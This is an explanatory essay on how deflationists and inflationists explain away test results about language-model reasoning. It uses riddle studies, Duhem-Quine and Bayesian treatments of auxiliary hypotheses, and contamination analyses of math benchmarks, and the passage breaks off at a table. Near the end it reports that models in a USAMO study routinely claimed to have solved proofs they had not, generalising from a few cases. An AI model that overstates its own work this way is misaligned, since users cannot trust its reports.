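# How both sides of the debate over language model understanding explain away unwelcome evidence

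## The two views and why one test cannot refute either

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text by predicting how a passage continues. They answer questions, write software and solve puzzles, but researchers disagree about how to explain this performance. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) write that some people credit the models with human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities, while others attribute their success to "shallow pattern matching".

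Tests have not settled the disagreement, partly because people on each side hold further assumptions that let them explain away an unwelcome result. Someone who thinks the models don't understand language can attribute a high score to memorization, and someone who thinks they do can attribute a low score to a faulty test. Such assumptions are sometimes correct, but it is hard to tell when.

### One result with two explanations

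*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem on a small scale. The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and wrote a second version of each without the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. The researchers asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all 60 questions ten times each, and asked 100 adults six questions each.

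The models answered 84.9 percent of the genuine riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones correctly, while the human participants answered 50.5 percent and 80.5 percent correctly. In 90.8 percent of their errors on altered riddles, the models gave a trick solution when a literal answer would have been enough.

Anyone who believes that models do not reason can explain this easily. The riddles and their answers are all over the internet, so a model retrieves the stored answer even when a changed word has made it wrong. Fascendini and colleagues lean towards this explanation and have some direct evidence for it. They gave each model the first 40 percent of each genuine riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best recall, reproducing 43 percent of the riddles nearly verbatim. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to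 solve it and the less likely it was to get the altered version right. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar finding for logic puzzles. Models that were almost perfect on 25 well-known puzzles did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions of them.

People who think that models do reason can accept all of these figures. The models had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none ran in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The experiment can therefore be read as measuring first guesses, and a trick is a sensible first guess because a question in the form of a riddle nearly always has one. Fascendini and colleagues anticipate this last point and reply that it changes only how the failure is described, because either way the models did not check whether the content called for a trick. Their reply seems right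 for most of the nine models but fits Gemini 3.1 Pro poorly. Gemini recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86.0 percent of the altered versions correctly, against 34.6 percent for Claude, so a model can evidently memorize the riddles and still answer the question it is given.

Even that exception has a sceptical explanation, since altered puzzles may also have found their way into the training text. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) give a similar explanation for Colin Fraser's "Dumb Monty Hall problem", a reworking of a famous game-show question. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but models were solving it a year or so later. Collins and Thorne argue that this happened because people had written about the problem in the meantime, or engineers had put in a correction by hand, and not because the models had become better at reasoning.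 They then devised a new Monty Hall prompt, on which models and people gave starkly different answers, and predicted that the models would soon match people there too, for the same reasons. This is plausible, but the models would also match people if their reasoning had improved. On this account, failures therefore count against the models, while later successes are not treated as evidence of better reasoning.

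The excuse about thinking mode is easier to check, because Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) had already made a similar comparison in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, which included models that write out intermediate steps. They used 97 well-known puzzles and a trivialized version of each. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6 percent of the originals and 74.2 percent of the easy versions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8 to 62.9 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that does not write out such steps, fell from 79.4 to 17.5 percent. Written-out reasoning therefore does not remove the gap. It seems to narrow it, though the models also differ in age.

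Malek and colleagues also retold 64 of the easy versions in a new setting with the same logic, so that a puzzle about chameleons changing colour became one about football fans changing allegiance. Every model did better on the retold version than on the one that resembled the famous puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55 to 66 percent and o3 from 75 to 80. The researchers conclude that the failures came from the wording and from memory of the original, not from an inherent inability to reason. They also conclude that models mimic their training data and do not truly reason, so either side of the debate could quote them honestly.

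### What the two views claim

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines inflationists as those who hold that at least some attributions of mental states or capacities to language models are accurate or appropriate. Deflationists deny this, holding that a model's behaviour does not warrant the statement that it understands, reasons or believes.

By these definitions, an inflationist needs only one good attribution, while a deflationist has to reject them all. Few people defend either position about every capacity. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 for deflationism about semantic understanding, or grasping what words mean, and Anders Søgaard defended the opposite view in 2023. Neither position commits anyone to a view about consciousness or arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, are modest inflationists who would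 allow talk of a model's beliefs and desires but advise greater caution about conscious experience. The labels are therefore clear only when they name a capacity, as in "deflationary about reasoning". A person's core claim is the thesis they want to keep about that capacity, such as "this model cannot reason about word problems".

Some deflationary core claims do not depend on test scores. Trott's 2022 essay *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* separates "axiomatic rejection" from the "duck test". An axiomatic rejecter holds that models lack something that understanding requires by definition, such as a link between words and the world. A duck tester holds that whatever behaves as if it understands probably does. Trott points out that when a model matches people on a comprehension task, an axiomatic rejecter must conclude that the task is a bad measure. No score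 could refute this view, though an argument about the definition might.

### How a model produces an answer

Developers first cut text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. One common method, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The developers then train the model on very large collections of text, much of it from the internet, to predict each token from the tokens before it. Further training on instructions with example answers and on human ratings of answers makes the model more useful as an assistant. To answer a question, the model produces a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. Developers train "reasoning" models to produce intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before the final reply.

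Both sides can use these details. Those who doubt that models understand can point out that a test published online may be in the training text, a problem known as contamination. Outsiders can seldom check, because companies rarely release the text. Those who think models do understand can point out that a model receives tokens and has no direct access to letters. Asked to count the r's in "strawberry", it may be working from "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare the resulting mistake to a limit of perception, which does not support strong conclusions about the model's cognitive abilities.

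That argument relies on a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced for human speakers. Competence is what a system can do under ideal conditions, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models and warn against reading every failure as a lack of competence. Auxiliary factors can hide a competence, the most familiar being a task demand, which is a difficulty in the test unrelated to the capacity being tested. Others are limits on computation and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

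Defenders of model understanding also excuse errors that resemble human slips. Many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, but nobody concludes that these people cannot reason. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models which give a stock answer to an altered riddle may be making much the same mistake. They admit that people may be less prone to it with riddles, and the human scores on the cowboy and his companions support this. The competence defence is legitimate in principle, but it needs a limit, because no test could detect a competence that never shows in performance.

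### Why an experiment tests a group of hypotheses

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem early in the twentieth century. He argued that "the physicist can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test", because a prediction follows from a group of hypotheses taken together. If the prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but the experiment does not show which.

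Grzankowski and colleagues call the reasoning behind tests like the riddle experiment the robustness strategy. If a model has some capacity, it should succeed on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough, so failure on one kind should lower confidence that it has the capacity. But the ability to reason about word problems is enough to solve the altered riddles only if the wording is clear, the required format leaves room for reasoning and the marking is accurate. These extra assumptions are auxiliary hypotheses, and a failure can be blamed on any of them. A deflationist who predicts failure also needs auxiliary hypotheses, for instance that the altered versions were absent from the training text and that no shortcut (a rule that gives right answers without the capacity) solves them.

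Researchers can test some auxiliary hypotheses separately. Fascendini and colleagues used another language model to mark the answers, so they had a person independently mark 240 of them and found close agreement. That check makes bad marking a weak excuse. But there is no fixed list of possible excuses to rule out. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) summarizes Duhem's point that one can never be sure of having accounted for every auxiliary assumption.

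In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument beyond physics to all beliefs, including mathematics and logic. He argued that hypotheses face observation "as a corporate body", so someone who gets a surprising result has wide latitude over which belief to revise. In the dispute about language models, people can also revise what they mean by "understand".

Karl Popper worried about how scientists use this latitude, and Gershman (2018) recounts his example in *How to never be wrong*. Physicists in the late nineteenth century believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, and experiments by Michelson and Morley appeared to contradict this. FitzGerald and Lorentz rescued the theory by supposing that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to produce the results. Popper complained that the proposal "merely served to restore agreement between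 theory and experiment". An auxiliary hypothesis is ad hoc in this sense if it is adopted only to save a core claim, has no independent support, and yields no new prediction.

Imre Lakatos was more tolerant. He described a scientific research programme as a hard core of central theses surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses. Scientists adjust the belt to keep the core, sometimes for centuries, and Lakatos did not think this irrational in itself. He called a programme progressive if, over time, its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if each adjustment only accommodates a result that is already known. By this standard, a single failed test cannot condemn a programme, but a long run of adjustments that lead to no new predictions can.

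The form of an explanation that rescues a theory from contrary evidence reveals little about whether the explanation is right. Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would explain the irregularities, and a year later observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also departed from the Newtonian prediction, so Le Verrier used the same method to infer another planet, which he called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but there was no such planet. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without one.

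Le Verrier defended Newton's theory both times by assuming an unseen planet. Gershman counts Neptune as an ad hoc hypothesis because Le Verrier and Adams designed it to fit the anomaly. On the narrower definition, neither hypothesis was ad hoc at the start, since each gave astronomers something new to look for. They found Neptune but not Vulcan. The Vulcan hypothesis would have become ad hoc if a defender had answered every failed search with a new reason for the planet's absence.

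The assumptions in the riddle dispute divide in the same way. "The model had seen the puzzle" implies that it will do worse on puzzles it cannot have seen. "The model had no room to think" implies that more room will raise its score. Someone who checks these implications is doing what the searchers for Neptune did. It is also reasonable to doubt an auxiliary hypothesis before a well-supported core claim, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how much confidence in each should fall. The table lists the main protective assumptions on each side.

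| Who uses it | Protective assumption | What it says about the unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|
| Deflationists, about a success | Memorization | The model met the test items, or close copies, in its training text. |
| | Later correction | People wrote about the earlier failure, or engineers fixed it by hand. |
| | Shortcut | A rule gave the right answers without the capacity. |
| | Missing requirement | Understanding needs something that the test does not measure. |
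| | Superfluous explanation | Training to predict the next token accounts for the behaviour without any understanding. |
| Inflationists, about a failure | Task demand | A difficulty irrelevant to the capacity got in the way. |
| | Output limit | The model had too little room to write out its reasoning. |
| | Human parity | People make comparable mistakes and still count as reasoners. |
| | Current model only | The failure belongs to one model, and a later one will pass. |

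## How blame is divided between a claim and its assumptions

A failed prediction should lower confidence in both a core claim and its auxiliary hypotheses, but seldom by the same amount. One way to work out how much confidence in each should fall is the Bayesian approach, which treats a person's confidence as a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule. This rule relates the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence to its probability before.

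### A formula for dividing the blame

In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2001) proposed a simple way to divide blame between a claim and its assumptions. Gershman uses it to explain why beliefs so often survive contrary evidence. Let *h* be the core claim, *a* an auxiliary hypothesis and *d* the result. Together, *h* and *a* imply that *d* will not happen, though neither implies this alone. P(h) is a person's confidence in *h* before the result, P(h|d) is their confidence in *h* after it, and P(a|h) is their confidence in *a* assuming *h* is true.

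The formula makes the strong assumption that the result *d* bears on the core claim *h* only by refuting the combination of *h* and the auxiliary *a*. That leaves three possibilities, in which only *h* is true, only *a* is true, or both are false. Gershman gives *d* a probability of 1 under all three, so it can't favour one over another.

The derivation is short. Before the result, the refuted combination had probability P(a|h)P(h), so the survivors share what is left, 1 − P(a|h)P(h). The core claim is true in only one of them, which had probability P(h)(1 − P(a|h)). Dividing this by the total for all three gives the new confidence:

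P(h|d) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

Suppose a deflationist gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a model lacks some capacity, and only 0.3 to the auxiliary assumption that the test items were not in its training data. Then the model passes the test. This rules out the combination of the claim and the assumption, which had probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and leaves 0.76. Of that, 0.56 is the probability that the model lacks the capacity and had seen the items. Confidence in the claim therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.56/0.76, or about 0.74.

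Now suppose that auditors had searched the training data before the test and found no trace of the items, raising the deflationist's confidence in the auxiliary to 0.95. The refuted combination of core claim and auxiliary then had probability 0.76, and the core claim is true in only 0.04 of the remaining 0.24. The same pass lowers confidence in the core claim from 0.8 to about 0.17.

The auxiliary assumption that the items were unseen also takes some of the blame. If the deflationist thinks contamination is equally probable whether or not the model has the capacity, the pass lowers their confidence in that assumption from 0.3 to 0.08 without the audit, and from 0.95 to 0.79 with it. The deflationist who stays at 0.74 has not reasoned badly. Gershman stresses that a strong prior belief can withstand contrary evidence without any motivated reasoning.

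The formula is easier to use with odds. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the result multiplies those odds by 1 − P(a|h), the probability the person gives to their excuse. If five tests each have a separate excuse with probability 0.7, five passes lower the deflationist's confidence to about 0.40. If one excuse with the same probability covers all five, such as that the developers train on every published test, the first pass lowers confidence to 0.74 and the other four leave it there. A sweeping excuse therefore protects a claim better against repeated passes, but it is harder to support, since it can't be more probable than any of the narrower excuses it includes.

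Most predictions also depend on several auxiliary assumptions. If three independent assumptions each have probability 0.9, all three are true with probability 0.73, and a model passing the test lowers the deflationist's confidence in their claim only from 0.8 to 0.52. Each assumption is unlikely to be false, but together they take a good deal of the blame.

### The same calculation for a failure

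An inflationist can use the formula when a model fails a test. Suppose the core claim, that the model has the capacity, has a probability of 0.7, and the auxiliary, that the test added no irrelevant difficulty, has a probability of 0.4. The failure lowers confidence in the capacity from 0.7 to 0.58. If researchers had already shown that the model could follow the instructions and fit its working into the permitted length, raising the auxiliary's probability to 0.9, the same failure would lower confidence in the capacity to 0.19.

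On both sides, the damage to a claim depends heavily on how well someone has checked the auxiliary. Probability theory does not require that check to come before the test. If the auditors searched the training data after the pass and reported the same thing, the deflationist would still end at 0.17, provided that the report depended only on what was in the data. But a person who knows the result can pick the probability that protects their claim. A deflationist who wants to stay at least 70 percent confident only has to say that the chance of the items being unseen was 0.4, and it is hard to show that this is unreasonable if nobody has looked at the training data. People who check only after unwelcome results also scrutinize those results more than welcome ones. Researchers should therefore check the auxiliaries, and both sides should state their probabilities, before anyone knows the score.

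People who hold different auxiliary assumptions can move further apart after reading the same evidence. Gershman describes a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each group became more confident in its original opinion. Jern and colleagues later showed that a rational Bayesian who suspects researchers of bias could do the same, because an unfavourable study strengthens that suspicion. Two readers of a paper about language models could diverge in this way if one suspects contamination and the other suspects badly made tests.

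### How strongly a result favours either view

Strevens's formula assumes that every possibility the result leaves open would have made that result certain, which is rarely true of real excuses. A model may get a question wrong even if the question was in its training data. In the first example, if contamination would produce a pass only half the time, while a capable model would always pass, the deflationist's confidence falls to 0.58 instead of 0.74.

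A fuller calculation starts from how probable the result was on each view, allowing for everything that might have been going on if that view were true. Each auxiliary gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

P(d | view) = the sum, over all auxiliaries, of P(d | view, auxiliary) × P(auxiliary | view)

The likelihood ratio is this average for one view divided by the average for the other. A person's new odds are their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

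Suppose a test uses fresh problems, meaning problems first published after the model was trained. The numbers here are invented. The test has a 0.9 chance of being clear. A capable model passes a clear test with probability 0.9 and an unclear one with probability 0.2, so its overall chance of passing is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The test also has a 0.9 chance of being free of contamination and shortcuts. An incapable model passes with probability 0.05 if the test is free of them and 0.9 if it is not, so its overall chance of passing is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135. A capable model is therefore about 6 times as likely to pass as an incapable one, and a pass lowers a deflationist's confidence that the model is incapable from 0.8 to 0.39.

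Only one number changes in the second row of the table. The chance that the test is free of contamination and shortcuts drops to 0.1 because the problems have been on the internet for years. In the third row, the problems are fresh again, but the test has only a 0.1 chance of being clear.

| Test | Chance of a pass if the model has the capacity | Chance of a pass if it lacks it | How far a pass favours the capacity | How far a failure favours its absence |
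|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh and probably clear | 0.830 | 0.135 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Long published | 0.830 | 0.815 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Fresh but probably confusing | 0.270 | 0.135 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Neither a pass nor a failure on the long-published test should change anyone's view of whether the model has the capacity. A failure on the confusing test is very weak evidence against the capacity, but a pass is still some evidence for it, because a model without the capacity would be even less likely to pass than a model with it.

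### Objections to the Bayesian treatment

The philosopher Jon Dorling gave the standard Bayesian account of blame in 1979. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) examines his example, which comes from astronomy. Newtonian calculations of the moon's secular acceleration, a slow change in its orbital speed, disagreed with observation. The auxiliary assumption was that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling imagined a scientist who gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. This scientist also thought the observed value was 50 times as probable if the auxiliary was false as if the auxiliary was true and Newton wrong. On these numbers, the theory's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.897 and the auxiliary's from 0.6 to 0.003. The main objection to this account is about where the probabilities come from.

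Strevens argued that this standard solution begs the question against those who claim the problem has no solution. The factor of 50 already favors blaming the auxiliary, and anyone who thinks evidence can't single out a culprit has no reason to accept that factor. His own formula needs no such factor, because it treats all the surviving possibilities alike.

The formula depends on the strong assumption described above. *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (Fitelson and Waterman, 2005) replied that this idealization is far stronger than it appears and oversimplifies the problem. Gershman acknowledges that the formula fails when a result affects the core claim in other ways, but describes such cases as probably rare. They look common in the dispute over language models, where examples include contamination that produces a pass half the time and any partial shortcut. The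 formula is a good guide to why a checked auxiliary matters, but the averaged ratio is safer when the numerical result matters.

Mayo's objection is more fundamental, since it applies to any calculation that begins with personal degrees of belief. She points out that swapping the theory's and the auxiliary's numbers in Dorling's exercise shifts the blame to the theory. A Bayesian can reconstruct either verdict without showing which one is warranted. Mayo also separates having positive grounds to blame an auxiliary from merely lacking grounds to clear it. In the first example above, the pass raised the deflationist's confidence in contamination from 0.7 to 0.92, though nobody had opened the training data. A Bayesian can correctly answer that a person with those opinions ought to believe this, but that gives an inflationist with other opinions no reason to agree. On Mayo's account, the deflationist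 may say that nobody has ruled out contamination, but not that it happened.

Mayo's alternative is to test the auxiliary assumption separately. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Duhem had compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart as a watchmaker does a watch. Mayo accepts the comparison but replies that doctors test for strep throat without listing every other illness that could explain the symptoms.

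One of her methods is to give the suspected factor a very good chance of producing the effect and see whether it does. Someone who attributes a model's pass to contamination could train a comparable model on the test items and measure how much its score rises. If the rise is too small to explain the pass, they can no longer blame contamination, however common it is.

The method also exposes excuses that people find by searching for them. Mayo imagines a researcher who expects a treatment to cause lung cancer but finds no excess cases. The researcher searches the data and proposes that the exposed group took more vitamins, which cancelled out the harm. This explanation fits the data, but such a search would probably have turned up something even if the treatment were harmless. An inflationist who searches for awkward wording in a test that a model failed has the same problem until someone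 rewrites the questions and tests the model again.

Like Mayo, Elliott Sober is dissatisfied with subjective probabilities, which he thinks give nobody a reason to blame one hypothesis more than another. In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), he compares only how probable the observation is on each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary. He imagines two companies that each try a tuberculosis test on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to. One company's test is positive for 997 of the sick and 2 of the healthy, and the other's for 990 and 5. A man named Newman tests positive, but nobody knows which test he took. With the first test, his result is about 500 times as probable if he is sick as if he is healthy, and with the second, about 200 times. But the result is almost no evidence about which test he took. Evidence can therefore bear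 heavily on a hypothesis and barely on an auxiliary, contrary to Quine's view that beliefs can be tested against observation only as a whole.

The example works because the companies calibrated their kits on people whose condition they already knew. Galileo similarly checked his telescope on ships' flags and distant buildings before pointing it at Jupiter. Researchers who test language models have less to calibrate on, because people dispute whether any model has the capacity being tested. They can try a test on people, who have the capacity, and on simple programs that plainly lack it. But a test that works on people might not work on models, just as Galileo's contemporaries could wonder whether a telescope that was reliable for viewing ships was also reliable for viewing planets.

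Sober also identifies a weakness that affects the averaged ratio. A vague hypothesis covers many specific ones, so its likelihood is a weighted average of theirs, and the weights often have no objective basis. His example is how probable each rival to Newton's theory would be if Newton's theory were false. "The model lacks the capacity" is also vague, since such a model might recite answers, use any of several shortcuts or guess. The weights in the table are opinions until someone measures contamination or finds the shortcuts.

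Sober describes cases in which two rival packages of hypothesis and auxiliary assumption predict an observation equally well, as when Descartes's evil demon produces the same experiences as a normal world. Two explanations of a model's high score on a published test can come close to this: that it lacks the capacity but saw the answers, and that it has the capacity and did not see them. Further analysis of the score won't show which is right, but testing the model on new problems might.

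### Four questions for any auxiliary hypothesis

Even without agreed probabilities, people on either side can ask the following about an excuse.

1. Is it independently supported? There should be some evidence for it besides the result it explains away. In Gershman's Bayesian terms, an ad hoc hypothesis is just one with a low prior probability that makes the result highly probable. Its good fit is therefore no recommendation, since its author designed it to fit.
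2. Does it predict something new? "The instructions were confusing" predicts that the same model will do better when someone rewrites them. An excuse that would have fitted a pass and a failure equally well predicts nothing.
3. Has anyone checked that prediction? In the 1920s Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen that indicated charged particles, while Rutherford's assistants, in similar experiments, did not. It would have been easy for Rutherford's side to call the other observers unreliable and leave it there. His colleague James Chadwick instead tested them under conditions in which no particles could have been emitted, and they reported flashes at the same rate.
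4. Would its user accept it from the other side? A deflationist who says that memorized text produced a pass should be willing to hear that memorized text caused a failure, as when a model gives the famous answer to an altered riddle. An inflationist who blames awkward wording for a failure should allow that helpful wording may have produced a pass. Anyone who refuses needs a reason why the two cases differ, and that reason is itself an auxiliary hypothesis that someone can check.

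## Explaining success as memorization

"The model memorized the test" can mean any of three claims, which predict different results. The exact-item claim is that the training text contained the test question and its answer. The near-copy claim is that it contained a question that differed only in names, numbers or wording. The familiar-method claim is that it contained many questions that the same method solves, though perhaps none that looked much like the test question.

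| Claim | Where the model should succeed | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact item | Questions published before its training ended | Any question written later, however similar |
| Near copy | Later questions that reword or renumber an old one | Later questions with no close counterpart |
| Familiar method | Later questions of a well-practised kind | Questions that no well-practised method solves |

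A deflationist whose explanation is challenged can move down this table. Suppose a model solves a competition problem and a deflationist says it had seen the answer. When someone points out that the organizers published the problem yesterday, the deflationist replies that the model must have seen one like it. When a search turns up nothing similar, the deflationist says the model has seen thousands of problems of this kind. Each reply is easier to believe than the one before but is a weaker objection. Reciting an answer takes no mathematical ability, but a model that works out which method fits a new problem and carries it through has at least part of what a mathematics exam measures.

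Strevens's formula shows how much a deflationist gains by moving from the exact-item claim to the familiar-method claim. Suppose they are 80 percent confident that a model lacks the capacity, and the model then passes the test. If they gave the exact-item claim a probability of 0.02, their confidence falls to about 7 percent. If they instead gave the familiar-method claim a probability of 0.9, it falls only to 78 percent. The second figure depends on the assumption that a model can know the method, apply it correctly to a new problem and still lack the capacity. A deflationist who makes this move needs to defend that assumption, because the original argument no longer supports their conclusion.

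### Closed data and a rewritten test

Because most training text is secret, outsiders can rarely check directly even whether a model was trained on the exact test questions, and Grzankowski and colleagues call questions written specially for a test the gold standard. Many developers delete training text that shares long strings of words with known tests, but outsiders can't check how thoroughly they do it, which makes it hard to credit the careful ones. Reworded questions may also survive the filter.

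Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, got around the secrecy by writing a new version of an existing test. The original, GSM8k, is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021 and that developers have since used to advertise their models. The researchers, at Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from a language model, and called the set GSM1k. One problem is to find the price at which a shareholder must sell to make 24 dollars on six shares bought at 40 dollars each.

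The researchers checked whether the new questions were harder, since that could also explain lower scores on them. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training text predates GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

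Some models did worse on the new problems, by as much as 8 percent. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families dropped, whatever its size, while the strongest models of the day, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed almost no drop. The drops are good evidence that exposure to GSM8k had raised the scores of the models that did worse, but poor evidence that exposure alone explains their scores. Phi-2, which dropped by 6 percent, still solved more than half of the new problems, which cannot have been in its training text.

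Zhang and colleagues consider two possible reasons for that last result. The companies behind the strongest models may have been more careful to remove test questions from their training data, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. They lean towards the second reason because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for Mistral to have removed the questions only for its largest model. The argument is sensible, but it means that the test can't show whether a strong model had seen GSM8k, because a model that solves 95 percent of such problems unaided can gain at most five points by memorizing the answers.

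Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect exposure from the models themselves. Because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on, they compared the probability each model assigned to the GSM8k questions with its drop in score on the new ones. The two were only loosely related. They report 0.36 as the squared correlation in one place and as the correlation itself in another, and even if it is the squared correlation, almost two thirds of the variation is unexplained. The base version of Mixtral-8x22b assigned the questions the lowest probability of any model and the instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet both had similar drops.

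Llemma is a family of mathematics models whose developers published the training text, so it can be searched for test questions. The developers found a very small number from GSM8k, but the models did about as well on GSM1k. Finding a test question in the training text therefore does not show that the model passed because of it. A score can also be inflated when the training text contains no test questions, because a developer can collect practice material that resembles the test, or try several versions of a model and release the one that scores best.

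GSM1k can't settle whether models succeed only by reusing familiar methods. Its problems were modeled on GSM8k examples, which made the comparison fair but also guaranteed that the new problems would require familiar methods. Variation tests such as GSM-Symbolic, which changes names and numbers in GSM8k questions, are even less able to rule out reliance on near copies, because their own questions are near copies of GSM8k's. GSM1k also can't stay unseen forever, since testing a company's model means sending the company the questions.

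### Competitions as a supply of new problems

Mathematics competitions produce new problems every year, and their organizers check them for originality. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. Within hours, or at most a few days, of each competition, they copied out the problems, checked them for errors and gave each one to every model four times, using the developer's recommended settings. Training a model on new text takes much longer, so a model already available on the day of a competition could hardly have seen its problems.

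One of the competitions was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US olympiad. Each year it has 30 problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The 2024 problems had been online for a year, and developers often quoted scores on them. Balunovic and colleagues therefore compared each model's 2024 score with its 2025 score. Since one year's exam may be harder than another's, they used human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. In an invented example, if the top tenth of contestants scored at least 60 percent in 2025 and at least 65 percent in 2024, a model that scored 60 percent in 2025 should score about 65 percent on the 2024 problems.

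Many models scored well above this expectation on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 points. Alibaba's open model QwQ-Preview-32B exceeded it by about 40 points. It answered 33 percent of the 2025 problems correctly. If the 2024 exam was about as hard, the model must have memorized the answers to about six in ten of the problems it could not solve. The researchers made the same comparison for the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less prominent and so less likely to appear in training text, and found a much smaller gap.

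The gap on AIME could have other causes. With 30 problems, a 10-point gap is three problems, which could be luck for one model but not for many at once. Across the 2025 competitions, models averaged 69 percent on number theory and 49 percent on combinatorics, so a different mix of topics could make an exam harder for them but not for people. But a change of topics would have affected QwQ-Preview about as much as similar models, and can't explain a 40-point gap. For AIME 2024, the exact-item claim correctly explains a substantial part of many scores.

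The memorization explanation fails for AIME 2025. OpenAI published the o3-mini system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, in January 2025, before the competition took place in February. On its highest setting, o3-mini answered 86.7 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 84.4 percent for the top 1 percent of human contestants. The best score that Balunovic and colleagues report, 95 percent for GPT-5, is weaker evidence because OpenAI released that model six months after the contest.

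Models could still have benefited from having seen near copies of the problems. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and reports on what it finds, to look for older versions of the 2025 problems. It found similar versions of eight AIME problems, most of them on Mathematics Stack Exchange, and of one HMMT problem. The researchers say that these were mostly easy problems and did not affect the overall results. The AIME score of o3-mini supports this. It amounts to 26 problems out of 30, so even if the model got all eight familiar problems right from memory, it solved 18 of the other 22. The search may have missed some copies, but it would have to have missed many more for memorization to explain the score.

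Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, consider contamination likely even when a test uses fresh olympiad questions. They instead have a program generate problems from more than a quadrillion possibilities for each type. A training text containing a trillion of them would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any given problem. This thoroughly answers the claim that models memorized the exact problems, but it does less to rule out memorized near copies. One task is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and the program varies the number of disks, the letters on the pegs and the starting position. Knowing the standard solution helps a great deal with every version.

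### Two years of olympiad proofs

AIME answers are only numbers, which a model may reach by spotting a pattern or trying many cases, whereas the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six USAMO problems within hours of their release in March 2025. Four judges, who had all competed on their countries' olympiad teams or in the final selection for them, wrote a marking scheme. Two of them marked each problem, giving each proof up to seven points.

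Seven of the eleven models scored below 5 percent, and only one of their 168 attempts earned full marks. o3-mini, which had matched the best high-school contestants on AIME a month earlier, scored 0.9 points out of 42. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and they often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general. Petrov and colleagues trace some of this to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model when its final answer is right. On problem 5, QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the condition, but it reported only the number 2 because it had concluded that the answer had to be a single whole number.

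To a deflationist, this was strong support for a version of the familiar-method claim, because the models had practised finding answers but not writing proofs, and could do only what they had practised. An inflationist could accept all of this and add that most people who have never written a proof would also do badly.

Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives the scores as percentages and shows when each model was released relative to the contest, because memorization of the exact problems can be ruled out only for models released beforehand.

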